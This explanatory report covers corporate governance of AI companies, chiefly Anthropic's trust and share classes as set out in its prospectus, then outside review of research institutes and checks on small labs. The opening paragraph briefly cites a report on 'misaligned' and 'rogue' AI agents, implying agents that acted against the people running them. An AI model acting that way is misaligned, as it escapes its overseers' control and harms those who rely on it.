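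Officials may get those dates first. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual states. The four include California, where Bonta has served OpenAI with a subpoena, but not Delaware. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to concentrate on management's decisions instead of treating the agents as rogues that acted alone. To do that, Bonta, who negotiated the agreement, would have to request the committee's minutes as well as the engineers' logs.

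## Does an independent trust keep Anthropic to its mission?

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, lets outsiders with no financial stake in the company choose most of its board. At OpenAI, by contrast, most of the people who can dismiss the company's directors are those same directors. Anthropic's outsiders are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries. Anthropic described the arrangement in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to the filing, the trust exists to help ensure that managers responsibly balance the company's goals as a public benefit corporation (PBC).

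The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. The company's seven founders control the other three seats and most other matters that shareholders vote on, so whether the trustees or the founders prevail in a disagreement depends on the issue.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic separates votes from money by issuing five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
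|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

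Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, so it had roughly 17 billion shares in total, of which the founders owned about 10%. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. The founders would then own about 2% of the company but still hold 50.1% of the general vote.

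The Class F share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave. If most of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. When only three founders are left, any two of them can cast the 50.1%. Those two could be Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board.

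### Who chooses the trustees

The trust has room for five trustees, who may not directly hold Anthropic stock. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's original explanation from 2023, describes trustees who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Four trustees were in office when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in 2026.

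For three years, outsiders could verify little about the trust's rules. On 22 October 2026, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its prospectus, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

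The prospectus makes several earlier accounts out of date. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a board of five, on which the trust would elect one director at first and eventually three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, has the right number of seats but describes the charter as it stood on 7 October, when ordinary shareholders elected two directors and preferred shareholders, investors with special rights, elected a third. The founders' special share now decides who fills all three seats. Outside investors therefore lost the one seat they used to fill just as Anthropic invited the public to buy shares.

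### Replacing the chief executive

The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, but the board can, normally by a majority vote. The four trust-elected directors can outvote Amodei, his sister and the third founder-elected director 4–3. If the four hesitate, the trustees can replace them with more willing directors. The founders' 50.1% doesn't help Amodei, because it does not count in elections for the trust's seats.

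The trust's majority is weaker than it looks because one of its four seats carries additional approval requirements, as a specialist in AI standards points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). If the approval has to come from someone close to management, the trustees can freely choose only three of the seven directors. The founders could also keep Amodei on the board as one of their own three directors, where he would help supervise his successor.

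Still, the trust should win this contest under the formal rules. Its directors would then face the same problem as OpenAI's old board, which had the votes to dismiss Sam Altman but lacked the support of his staff.

### Changing the trust's powers

The trust's special share has no expiry date, but others can change how much power it gives the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the listing, warned that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust. The October charter contained no such mechanism and barred anyone from converting the trust's share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent. loops therefore supposed that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was then secret.

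The essay's worry now holds more narrowly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Public investors cannot do so alone because they have at most 49.9% of the general vote. The employees vote through their Class E shares, which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as covering "specified protections".

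If the founders wanted to weaken the trust to enrich themselves, they would apparently have to persuade their own staff first, which is a worthwhile safeguard at a company where many people joined because of the mission. The safeguard would be much less useful if Amodei were dismissed. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave when its board removed Altman. If Anthropic's staff reacted the same way to Amodei's dismissal, they could vote with the founders to overrule the trust without having to threaten to leave. Employees who left for a competitor would lose their voting stock, and so their say in the decision.

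The trustees would presumably think about this before dismissing anyone. Their power over the chief executive is therefore strongest when the staff already have doubts about him.

### Stopping a release

The trust is weakest in disputes about a particular model. According to Popular AI, the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Release decisions fall under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for testing and safeguarding its most capable models. Under that policy, Sharma explains, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If Anthropic's safety staff wanted more time and Amodei didn't, he would normally prevail unless the board overruled him.

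One important exception applies when Anthropic argues that a dangerous model adds relatively little risk because other companies' models already pose much of it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on that argument, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This lets the trustees veto the excuse that a company in a race is most likely to use. But the veto applies only if somebody acknowledges that the report relies on the argument, and managers could avoid it by basing the case on something else. The veto also comes from a company policy, which is usually easier to change than a charter.

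In October, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both. Anthropic says the committee helps oversee safety, whereas OpenAI's committee has an explicit right to halt a release.

Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board over a release. Even without one, a board can generally give its chief executive orders, so the four trust-elected directors could insist on a delay. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, but that would be slow if the release were only days away. The prospectus also leaves open how managers, directors and trustees would settle a disagreement. Sharma asks who makes sure that managers get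 the required approvals before they proceed.

### How the design protects directors from shareholders

The best argument for the design is that Anthropic could go public without letting its new shareholders run it. The company told buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". An investment fund that bought a fifth of the Class A shares and demanded faster releases could not replace any director against the founders' wishes. Issuing more stock doesn't weaken the founders' majority either. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale held alongside it, and the buyers got no control over the board in return.

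If directors put the mission before profit, PBC law already protects them from losing a lawsuit over it, and the trust and the founders' share protect them from losing their seats. Legal protection alone may not reassure directors whose jobs depend on pleasing investors.

The protection should also outlast the founders. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms once the founders' share is gone, which would slow a takeover. The trust would still elect the majority of the board, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on.

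Investors in technology companies often accept unequal votes. Fifteen of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose figures Lichtenberg cites, found that technology companies listing since 1980 with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests that giving up control hasn't greatly reduced shareholders' returns. It doesn't prove that unequal votes help, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand them.

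Anthropic's business partners can pressure it without holding any votes. Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets, and other contracts release money as Anthropic reaches agreed milestones, according to Rijo. If a six-month delay caused Anthropic to miss a target, it could lose funding it had planned to spend on computing, and the special shares would not prevent that.

### Empty seats and an untested power

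The trustees choose their own successors, and the founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier called relying on five individuals "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He thought the founders' involvement might either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. It could do both, because founders who care about safety would tend to pick trustees who share their views, and such trustees may be slow to notice when the founders go wrong.

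The trustees also have a lot to learn about a field that isn't their own. Mowshowitz thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the four trustees' careers in global health, national security, economics and physics support his view. They may be very good at judging whether a chief executive is honest, but they would find it harder to judge whether a safety test was adequate. At least two of them also have their own organisations to run. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists working inside the company. These evaluators could help if they report to the trustees as well as to managers.

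Vacancies have at times weakened the trust more than any rule has. Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had still not replaced him on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, so for more than four months the trust's directors did not have the majority that Anthropic presents as central to its governance. Under the charter in force at the time, Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split evenly over whether to delay a model, he would have decided. On a motion to dismiss him, he could not have broken a tie, and if he had also had to abstain, the trust's three directors could have won 3–2.

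One of the trust's own five seats was empty in October. Anthropic had announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, an expert in law and international affairs, was joining, but Lichtenberg's October list of four trustees did not include him. Finding a good trustee takes time, particularly when candidates are not allowed to own Anthropic stock. But an even number of trustees can deadlock, and they need to agree before they can replace a director.

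The trustees are not publicly known to have removed a director or used their powers against management. They have used their power to appoint directors, most recently when they put Narasimhan on the board in April. By the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed, their power to remove directors is still only a claim. The trustees may never have had cause to use it, or they may have settled disagreements in private.

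If the trustees neglected their job, few people could make them do it. To sue to enforce the trust agreement, an outside investor or group must hold at least 10% of the eligible voting power for a year beforehand and until the case ends. If the eligible shares were worth $1 trillion, that would be $100 billion of stock. By comparison, $2 million of stock is enough to sue a listed PBC's directors for failing to balance profit and purpose. Someone who first bought shares at the listing could not qualify before November 2027. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company have separate rights to enforce the agreement, so most of those who can enforce it are people the trust is supposed to supervise. Sharma's list of enforcers includes no public official, whereas two attorneys general can take OpenAI's foundation to court.

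The trust's control over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, where its shares trade. Controlled companies don't need an independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior manager, on its nominating committee. She cannot fill the trust's board seats, but a structure meant to keep managers in check has let her hold a role that most listed companies could not give her.

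The law requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement only every two years, but Anthropic (2026) published a *Public Benefit Report* and promised a new one every year. Anthropic wrote the assessment itself and chose the five goals it measured itself against, though the report ends with a commentary from the trust. That commentary would be much more useful to outsiders with a record of what the trustees had asked managers to change and whether the managers did so.

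### Lévesque's comparison of three companies

Lévesque doubts that structures like this one are enough. She compared the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct and concluded that all three follow the market. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, published her comparison on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public.

Her evidence comes from comparing the companies with one another and over time. If structure strongly determined conduct, Anthropic would behave noticeably differently from Alphabet, and OpenAI's behaviour would have changed each time it reorganised.

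Lévesque attributes the convergence partly to the cost of building AI. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion. A company that has to keep raising money may struggle to turn down a profitable product, no matter who elects its directors.

The comparison supports the claim that structure alone does not hold a company to its mission. It can't show that structure has no effect, because the three companies compete for the same customers and researchers. Suppose each of them rushed out a model in the same month. An outsider couldn't tell whether the trust had been useless or had given Anthropic two extra weeks of testing before competition forced a decision.

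OpenAI's history doesn't separate the causes either, because it changed its structure to raise the money it needed. Any change in its conduct after the reorganisation could be due to the new legal form, the new investors or the need for money that led to both.

Google is a more informative case because, for years, Alphabet could pay for DeepMind out of its other businesses without raising money from outside investors. If DeepMind still followed the market, a shortage of capital cannot be the whole explanation. But DeepMind faced the same competitors as the other labs and belonged to an ordinary company throughout, so its case cannot separate the effect of competition from that of ownership.

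A structure's successes are also harder to see than its failures. OpenAI's safety committee requested two delays, which the public learned about only because Musk sued. Anthropic's trustees may have talked managers out of something too. A study of public conduct would miss this kind of restraint and make all three structures look weaker than they are.

Anthropic's listing is a partial test of whether the trust keeps the company to its mission, because Anthropic now has far more money and the trust still elects four directors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand, and the $117 billion from the share sales brings that to about $248 billion. If a lack of cash stopped it from delaying models, delays should now be easier. But he also puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, more than three times its cash, and Anthropic will need to sell a lot of AI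 to pay for them.

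## How are independent research institutes reviewed from outside?

Anthropic's public benefit report is a self-assessment, but publicly funded research institutes usually have to undergo outside review. Every few years, a panel of outside scientists reads about the institute's work, visits for a few days, talks to staff and writes an assessment. The institute's funder then decides how to respond. According to the Max Planck Society's *Scientific Advisory Boards*, the society began setting up outside panels for its institutes in the 1970s. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, had reviews of this kind in 2023 and 2026. In between, a government minister told it what to work on.

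### From self-report to funding decision

The Max Planck Society and the Leibniz Association, both in Germany, publish detailed rules for reviewing their institutes. Max Planck institutes do basic research, and most are not separate legal entities from the society. The federal government and the states jointly fund the Leibniz institutes. The stages of a review are much the same in both organisations, but Max Planck institutes have more say than Leibniz institutes over who reviews them.

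A review starts with a report the institute writes about itself. Under the Max Planck Society's *Rules for Scientific Advisory Boards and Guidelines for Evaluation* (2023), each department gets up to ten pages and each junior research group up to five. Researchers list their publications but mark no more than five as the most important, and the panel receives those in full. This makes it harder to impress the panel with quantity alone. The institute must also explain what it did about the previous panel's recommendations.

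In Britain, the self-report can also be a request for money. Genome Research Limited, which runs the Wellcome Sanger Institute, included a section on risks and challenges and another requesting funding in its *Quinquennial Review 2021-2026*. An institute has little reason to dwell on its failures when it is asking for money, so the panel needs other sources.

A Max Planck institute nominates at least two people for every vacancy on its review panel. One of the society's vice presidents checks the list for bias and can reject names or add others, and the president makes the final choice. Panels normally have five to fifteen members, who as a rule come from outside the society. Nobody from a neighbouring institution should serve.

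The rules of the Leibniz Association (2012) give the institute less influence over who reviews it. The association's evaluation committee appoints two of its own members as chairs, normally one who knows the subject and one who doesn't, and the chairs pick the experts. The institute can suggest names beforehand and point out conflicts of interest afterwards. The panel also includes one federal and one state official. Normally the federal official must not supervise the institute, and the state official must not work for the state that hosts it.

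The visit usually lasts two days at a Leibniz institute, according to the Leibniz Association, and several days at a Max Planck institute. Researchers present their work and the panel questions them. The panel may learn the most from talking to people who have little power. A Leibniz panel meets employees without senior staff in the room, and a Max Planck panel can talk to the doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. If a doctoral student thinks her supervisor is hiding awkward results, this may be her best chance to tell an eminent scientist from another institution. She may still keep quiet because she will need a reference from that supervisor.

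The panel then writes its judgement in private. At Max Planck, the chair has two months to send it to the president, and members who disagree can have their views recorded. If the panel finds something particularly troubling, the chair also sends the president a confidential letter. The institute's directors don't receive the letter, but the person it concerns must hear what is in it, and the main report must at least allude to the problem.

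A Leibniz panel judges the institute, and the association's Senate, which also reads the institute's written reply, makes the recommendation about its funding. An institute that believes the panel got important facts badly wrong can ask for the report to go back to the panel. Separating the judgment from the funding recommendation probably makes it easier for scientists to criticise colleagues, since one harsh paragraph won't automatically close an institute.

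Whoever controls the money makes the final decision. For a Leibniz institute, that is the federal and state governments. For LIfBi, which studies how people's education unfolds over their lives, the governments were due to decide about two months after the Senate's statement. At Max Planck, the society's Executive Committee decides on any budget cut the president proposes.

### Four systems compared

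The Francis Crick Institute and the US government's research centres have reviews too, but their funders are more closely involved.

| System | Interval | Who picks the panel | What the public sees | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Planck Society | Usually three years, with a broader review every six | The society's president, after the institute nominates candidates | Very little, because the reports are confidential | A cut to a department's budget, normally of no more than 25% |
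| Leibniz Association | No more than seven years | Two chairs from the association's evaluation committee | The Senate's statement, the panel's report and the institute's reply | The end of joint government funding |
| Francis Crick Institute | Five years in name, although the 2022 funding decision covers seven | The funders' 2022 announcement does not mention a panel | The funding decision | Less core funding, or none |
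| US federally funded research centres | Before each renewal, so at least every five years | The rule requires no panel, and the sponsoring agency does the review | The rule requires no publication | The agency ends its sponsorship |

The Francis Crick Institute gets its core funding from the Medical Research Council, Cancer Research UK and Wellcome. In its accounts for the year to March 2021, the institute expected to settle its long-term funding through a five-yearly ("quinquennial") review (Francis Crick Institute, 2021). The three funders announced the result in *£1billion invested in the future of UK discovery science* (Francis Crick Institute, 2022). They praised the institute's discoveries but didn't say who had reviewed it or what the reviewers had criticised.

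The Francis Crick Institute's three funders all have seats on its board, so they can learn about a problem long before the next review, but a damning report would also reflect badly on them.

The American system is for federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term research for a government agency under contract. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory is one. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (1990), the US government's rulebook for buying goods and services, a sponsoring agreement lasts no more than five years at a time. Before renewing it, the agency must carry out the review described in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017-4 Reviewing FFRDC’s* (2026). The review should cover:

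- whether the agency still has the technical needs that the centre serves;
- whether somebody else could meet them;
- how efficiently and effectively the centre does so, and whether it remains objective, independent and up to date in its field;
- whether its managers keep costs under control;
- whether it still meets the legal criteria for a centre of this kind.

A German panel mainly judges the quality of an institute's science, while an American sponsoring agency considers whether it still needs the centre. An American centre could therefore lose its sponsor even if its research is excellent. If the agency withdraws, it must give other agencies that use the centre a chance to take over as sponsor.

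### How often reviews have consequences

Of the four systems, only the Leibniz Association's lets outsiders count how often institutes fail. The Association's Senate has four standard recommendations. It can support continued funding without conditions, ask for a progress report by a certain date, bring the next evaluation forward, or advise the governments to stop funding the institute. It can also recommend ending the funding for one part of an institute that has otherwise done well. The Senate publishes its statements, so anyone can count how often it chose each option. Doing the same for Max Planck would require access to confidential reports.

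Reviews also change institutes that stay open, so a count of closures would miss much of their effect. LIfBi, which Leibniz had evaluated positively, was amending its statutes in response to the panel's recommendations before the governments had decided on its funding. The threat of losing all its funding probably helped, although nobody had to carry it out. Governments would find it difficult to close institutes often, because closing one harms its best groups along with its worst.

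The Max Planck Society's cut is easier to use because it applies to a single department or research area. A department with a budget of €4 million would usually lose at most €1 million, which is a serious loss but lets it keep operating. The society can make the cut only as part of the broader evaluation held every six years. A department could therefore get a terrible report at an ordinary review and keep its full budget for another three years, even if it changed nothing.

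It's much harder to establish whether any of this improves research. Every Max Planck institute has a panel, so there are no similar institutes without one to compare them with. An institute that does better after a bad report might have improved anyway, because unusually poor years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. A funder could find out more by delaying reviews at randomly chosen institutes, then having scientists compare the institutes' work without knowing which reviews had been delayed. That would take many years, and a few badly run institutes would have longer to waste money.

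### The Alan Turing Institute's review in 2023

The Alan Turing Institute is a charity that gets most of its income from the government. Its core funder is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding body. Between May and December 2023, a panel with a chair, six outside members and an EPSRC adviser reviewed the institute. At the same time, UKRI separately audited the institute's governance and use of funds.

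EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) found strong evidence of high-quality research. One project had produced an AI system that could control a section of airspace in live trials with Britain's air traffic service. The panel also supported the institute's new strategy, Turing 2.0, which organised its research around three challenges: defence and national security, the environment, and health care.

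The panel was much less satisfied with how the institute ran. Its founding universities had set up a structure that drew the trustees into operational decisions and left other researchers feeling excluded. Some academics saw the institute as a competitor that duplicated what universities already did, though others told the panel the opposite. The institute's financial oversight wasn't good enough to show how it spent all of its public money. The new strategy did not specify what results to expect or which existing projects would stop.

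The panel therefore attached four conditions to future core funding. The institute had to reform its governance, explain what it would do under the new strategy, write a plan for carrying out that strategy, and produce a five-year financial plan. If the institute met these conditions, the panel thought it should receive at least £15 million a year.

In response to these conditions, the institute had substantially rewritten its constitutional documents by March 2024, according to its chief executive, Jean Innes. EPSRC awarded the institute £100 million over five years, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*. That is £20 million a year, a third more than the panel's minimum.

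The panel had also expressed confidence in the incoming chief executive and the chair of the trustees. But at the end of 2024, 93 staff signed a letter saying they had no confidence in the leadership team, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* (2025). That was roughly a fifth of the workforce. The panel may not have missed anything, since the chief executive was new when it met and the institute was cutting costs and jobs by the time of the letter. Even so, a panel that meets every five years won't detect a loss of confidence that develops in the second year.

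Staff had few places to take their concerns. Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers* reports that someone had already made a whistleblowing complaint to UKRI and an independent investigation found no concerns.

### The minister's letter

In July 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Douglas Gurr, asking for the institute to prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", under leaders who reflected that focus. Sovereign capabilities are technologies that a country can develop and run without depending on others. In the letter, quoted in Holyrood's *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*, Kyle acknowledged that the institute was independent, but argued that its reliance on public funding made it essential that taxpayers got value for money. Although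 he was asking for more influence over the institute, he also wanted it to depend less on government money from 2026–27.

Kyle had no legal authority over the charity's trustees, so his influence came from funding, which staff said he had threatened to withdraw. The new core grant alone was worth almost half as much per year as the institute's total income of £45 million in the year to March 2024.

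In August, staff filed a complaint with the Charity Commission accusing the institute's leaders of misusing public funds and presiding over a "toxic internal culture", according to Capital Business' *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* (2025), a copy of a BBC report. The staff also feared that the institute would collapse if Kyle carried out his threat. By then, the institute had warned about 50 of its more than 400 employees that they might lose their jobs.

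The trustees gave way quickly. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported that Innes and Gurr agreed on 15 August that the institute would do more defence and security work. Innes announced her resignation within three weeks. Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reported that the Charity Commission had by then opened a compliance case. A compliance case is less serious than the formal inquiry the commission held into Effective Ventures, and it does not imply wrongdoing.

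Kyle soon moved to another job, but his letter had lasting effects. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reported that the institute removed 78 projects from its portfolio as it shifted its focus towards defence and national security.

UKRI's midterm review, announced in April 2026, reached similar conclusions. In *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, UKRI again recognised "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but called the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The panel recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. It also wanted the institute to bring back outside scientific advice and scrutiny, agree with EPSRC on how to measure value for money, and give important stakeholders seats on the board. The institute and its incoming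 chief executive had until September to produce a plan for independent assessment.

The Alan Turing Institute's outlook had improved by the end of November, though shortly before some critics had wanted the government to wind it up. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress" and judged that the institute was on the right trajectory.

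### Quality or political priorities?

The institute answered to at least four parties in three years, with very different effects. EPSRC's panel changed how the institute governed itself, because the trustees had to meet the panel's conditions to get the money. Kyle changed what it worked on. The staff could question their leaders and condemn them in public, but they couldn't impose changes. The Charity Commission could have removed trustees, but it enforces charity law, which a well-run charity can follow while doing mediocre research.

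Innes resigned as chief executive after the staff letter, the minister's demand for new leaders and the complaint to the Commission. It's difficult to say which led to the resignation, since any of them might have been enough, but only the minister's demand carried financial pressure.

The pressure was arguably about performance. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) argued that researchers and former staff had long criticised the institute for having little impact on British AI and for failing to prepare the government for major technological developments. It portrayed the complaints of August 2025 as coming from people whose projects had been cut. The 2023 panel had also found real weaknesses, and the 2026 panel recommended bringing back outside scientific scrutiny, which implies that too little of it had survived.

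Lord Vallance, a government minister, told Parliament in September 2025 that the Alan Turing Institute needed to move from a broad portfolio of projects to a more focused model, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). The 2023 panel might well have agreed, since it had complained that nobody knew which old projects would end.

The demand for a narrower programme was at least partly a judgement about performance, but the decision to build that programme around defence was political. Neither review found that the institute's defence research was better than its research on health or the environment. The earlier panel had endorsed all three challenges and insisted that a national institute be "unbeholden to either corporate or other vested interests".

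A government is entitled to set priorities for public money. In *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, Packer quoted Kyle's department as saying it was fair for the department to have "some kind of input" when the institute relied so heavily on taxpayers. An employee replied that a single focus was too narrow for a national institute, because AI is useful in so many fields. Both have a point, and a panel of scientists could not settle the disagreement because it is about what the country needs.

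A review is harder to interpret when it mixes the two kinds of judgement. UKRI's verdict of "not yet satisfactory" on the Turing covered both alignment with national needs and value for money. An institute can fail on alignment because ministers have changed their minds, even if it has done nothing badly. Researchers considering joining the Turing, or universities considering working with it, would want to know which test it had failed and why.

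Political priorities can also change faster than research programmes. In 2026 the government decided to close Kyle's old department. In Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026), a former ministerial adviser took the decision as a sign that the new government wanted a "fresh start" on science funding. The institute had cut 78 projects to satisfy a minister who left within months, and it can't be sure his successors will want the same things for long.

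### What reviews cost

When quality is judged separately from funding, a funder can still steer an institute, but the steering is easier to see. If the German governments wanted to stop funding a Leibniz institute that did excellent research on an unfashionable subject, they would have to do so despite a favourable report that was already published or soon would be. The published 2023 review of the Turing similarly helped the institute's defenders by making it hard to claim that its research was worthless, but it gave them no say in the funder's decision.

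Having several funders may protect an institute better. When one of the Crick's founders reduced its contribution during the Covid-19 pandemic, the other core funders made up the whole difference, according to the Francis Crick Institute. If one funder withheld money to impose its preferred subject, the Crick could at least ask the others for help. The Turing depended mostly on one government, though the money came through different bodies.

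At the Max Planck Society, a review panel can criticise a director's choice of subject, but its recommendations don't affect the director's authority to decide what research to do. Directors can therefore pursue ideas that everyone else thinks are hopeless, whether they are gifted or just stubborn. The society can still limit this freedom by cutting a director's budget.

Reviews also take a lot of time. In a Max Planck institute with four departments and six junior groups, the individual reports could fill 4 × 10 + 6 × 5 = 70 pages, before adding sections on staff, budget and plans. An older Max Planck Society brochure, *Evaluation*, gives an average total of 100 to 600 pages, depending on the institute's size. At Leibniz, a two-day visit by a full panel of 16 takes 32 person-days, not counting travel or reading. Large institutes can employ administrators to handle much of this work, but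 a review on the same scale might take a lab of ten researchers most of a spring.

Regular reviews may make researchers more cautious. If a panel is coming in three years, a team has an incentive to choose a project that will yield papers by then over one that might produce nothing for five years and then something important. Max Planck tries to limit this by asking panels to judge originality and by looking back over six years at every second review. Leibniz institutes can go up to seven years between reviews, which leaves more room for slow work.

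Seven years is a long time between reviews of an AI institute, however. EleutherAI started as a group of volunteers, became a nonprofit and was sued, all within about three and a half years. EPSRC's panel observed that the field had changed during its eight-month review. An institute that studies the safety of current models could become irrelevant between two Leibniz evaluations, before a panel could notice and help. The Max Planck Society's president can order an extra review when there is good reason, and an AI institute would probably need extra reviews more often than an institute for the history of science.

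Panels can also be too friendly, because scientists who know enough to judge an institute have often worked with its staff and may later want a favour from them. The Max Planck rules generally exclude anyone who has a close collaboration with the scientists under review or who supervised one of them within the past six years. The president decides case by case whether someone who wrote a paper with them in that period may serve. A complete ban on recent co-authors would be simpler, but in a narrow field it could exclude nearly everyone who understood the work.

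For its six-yearly evaluations, the society also sends at least two scientists from outside the society to observe the panel meetings at every institute in the same broad field. They compare how each panel was put together, what the institutes told it and how strictly it applied the criteria. This can help reveal a panel whose members praised everything because they were friends of the institute. The observers report to the vice president responsible, and their report is confidential too, so the public has to trust the society to act on what they find.

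## Who checks a small research group's findings and funding?

A lab of ten people can't spend most of a spring on a review panel, and it may not have a funder that would send one. It has to rely on less time-consuming checks from referees, outside researchers willing to rerun its experiments, and donors who want a second opinion. Each sees only part of the lab's work. A referee who finds a mistake in a proof, for example, usually knows little about who funded the research.

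### Referees, replication and released code

Peer review costs a lab almost nothing, because journals and conferences organise it and the referees usually work unpaid. Referees judge whether a paper's methods support its conclusions. They are good at catching overstated claims and missing comparisons, but they seldom rerun the experiments, so they can miss a bug in the code or invented data. A lab can also avoid referees by posting its papers online.

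Even careful expert reviewers can miss many errors. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, hired mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) of several hundred very hard problems. Other expert mathematicians reviewed every problem. Second reviews that Epoch AI then arranged for a random sample suggested that about 1 problem in 20 had an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

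The corrected version came out a month later. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 135 problems needed corrections and Epoch AI removed another 12. That is 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. The two reviews may have counted errors differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. A small lab can now have an AI model check every proof and line of code, and have human reviewers check only what the model flags.

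Outsiders could not have found most of these errors, because Epoch AI has published only twelve of the problems. It has a good reason to keep the rest secret, since a model trained on the answers would get a meaningless score. Most labs have no such reason, and if they release their code and data, critics can look for mistakes without asking permission.

Released code also makes replication easier. Rerunning an experiment can expose a bug, a lucky result or a step that the paper left out, but an experiment can give the same answer every time and still measure the wrong thing. Outsiders also may not have the same model. OpenAI once reported a FrontierMath score of 32% that others couldn't reproduce. In *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant thought this was probably because OpenAI had tested its best internal version and Epoch AI had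 tested the public one.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

A referee judges one paper and doesn't have to say whether the lab's whole research programme deserves more money, but a donor can commission that judgement. In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving, according to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*) was deciding how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI was a nonprofit with a budget of about $2 million a year that worked on the mathematics of making advanced AI safe. It was outside mainstream academia, and its research problems often fitted no established field, so few people were clearly qualified to judge its work.

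MIRI chose five recent results that it considered particularly noteworthy. At the foundation's request, it favoured work by newer staff, which would help show what an additional researcher might contribute. Four of the results were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, a computer might have to estimate the chance that some very distant digit of pi is a 5. The other was about how an AI system could reason reliably about systems like itself.

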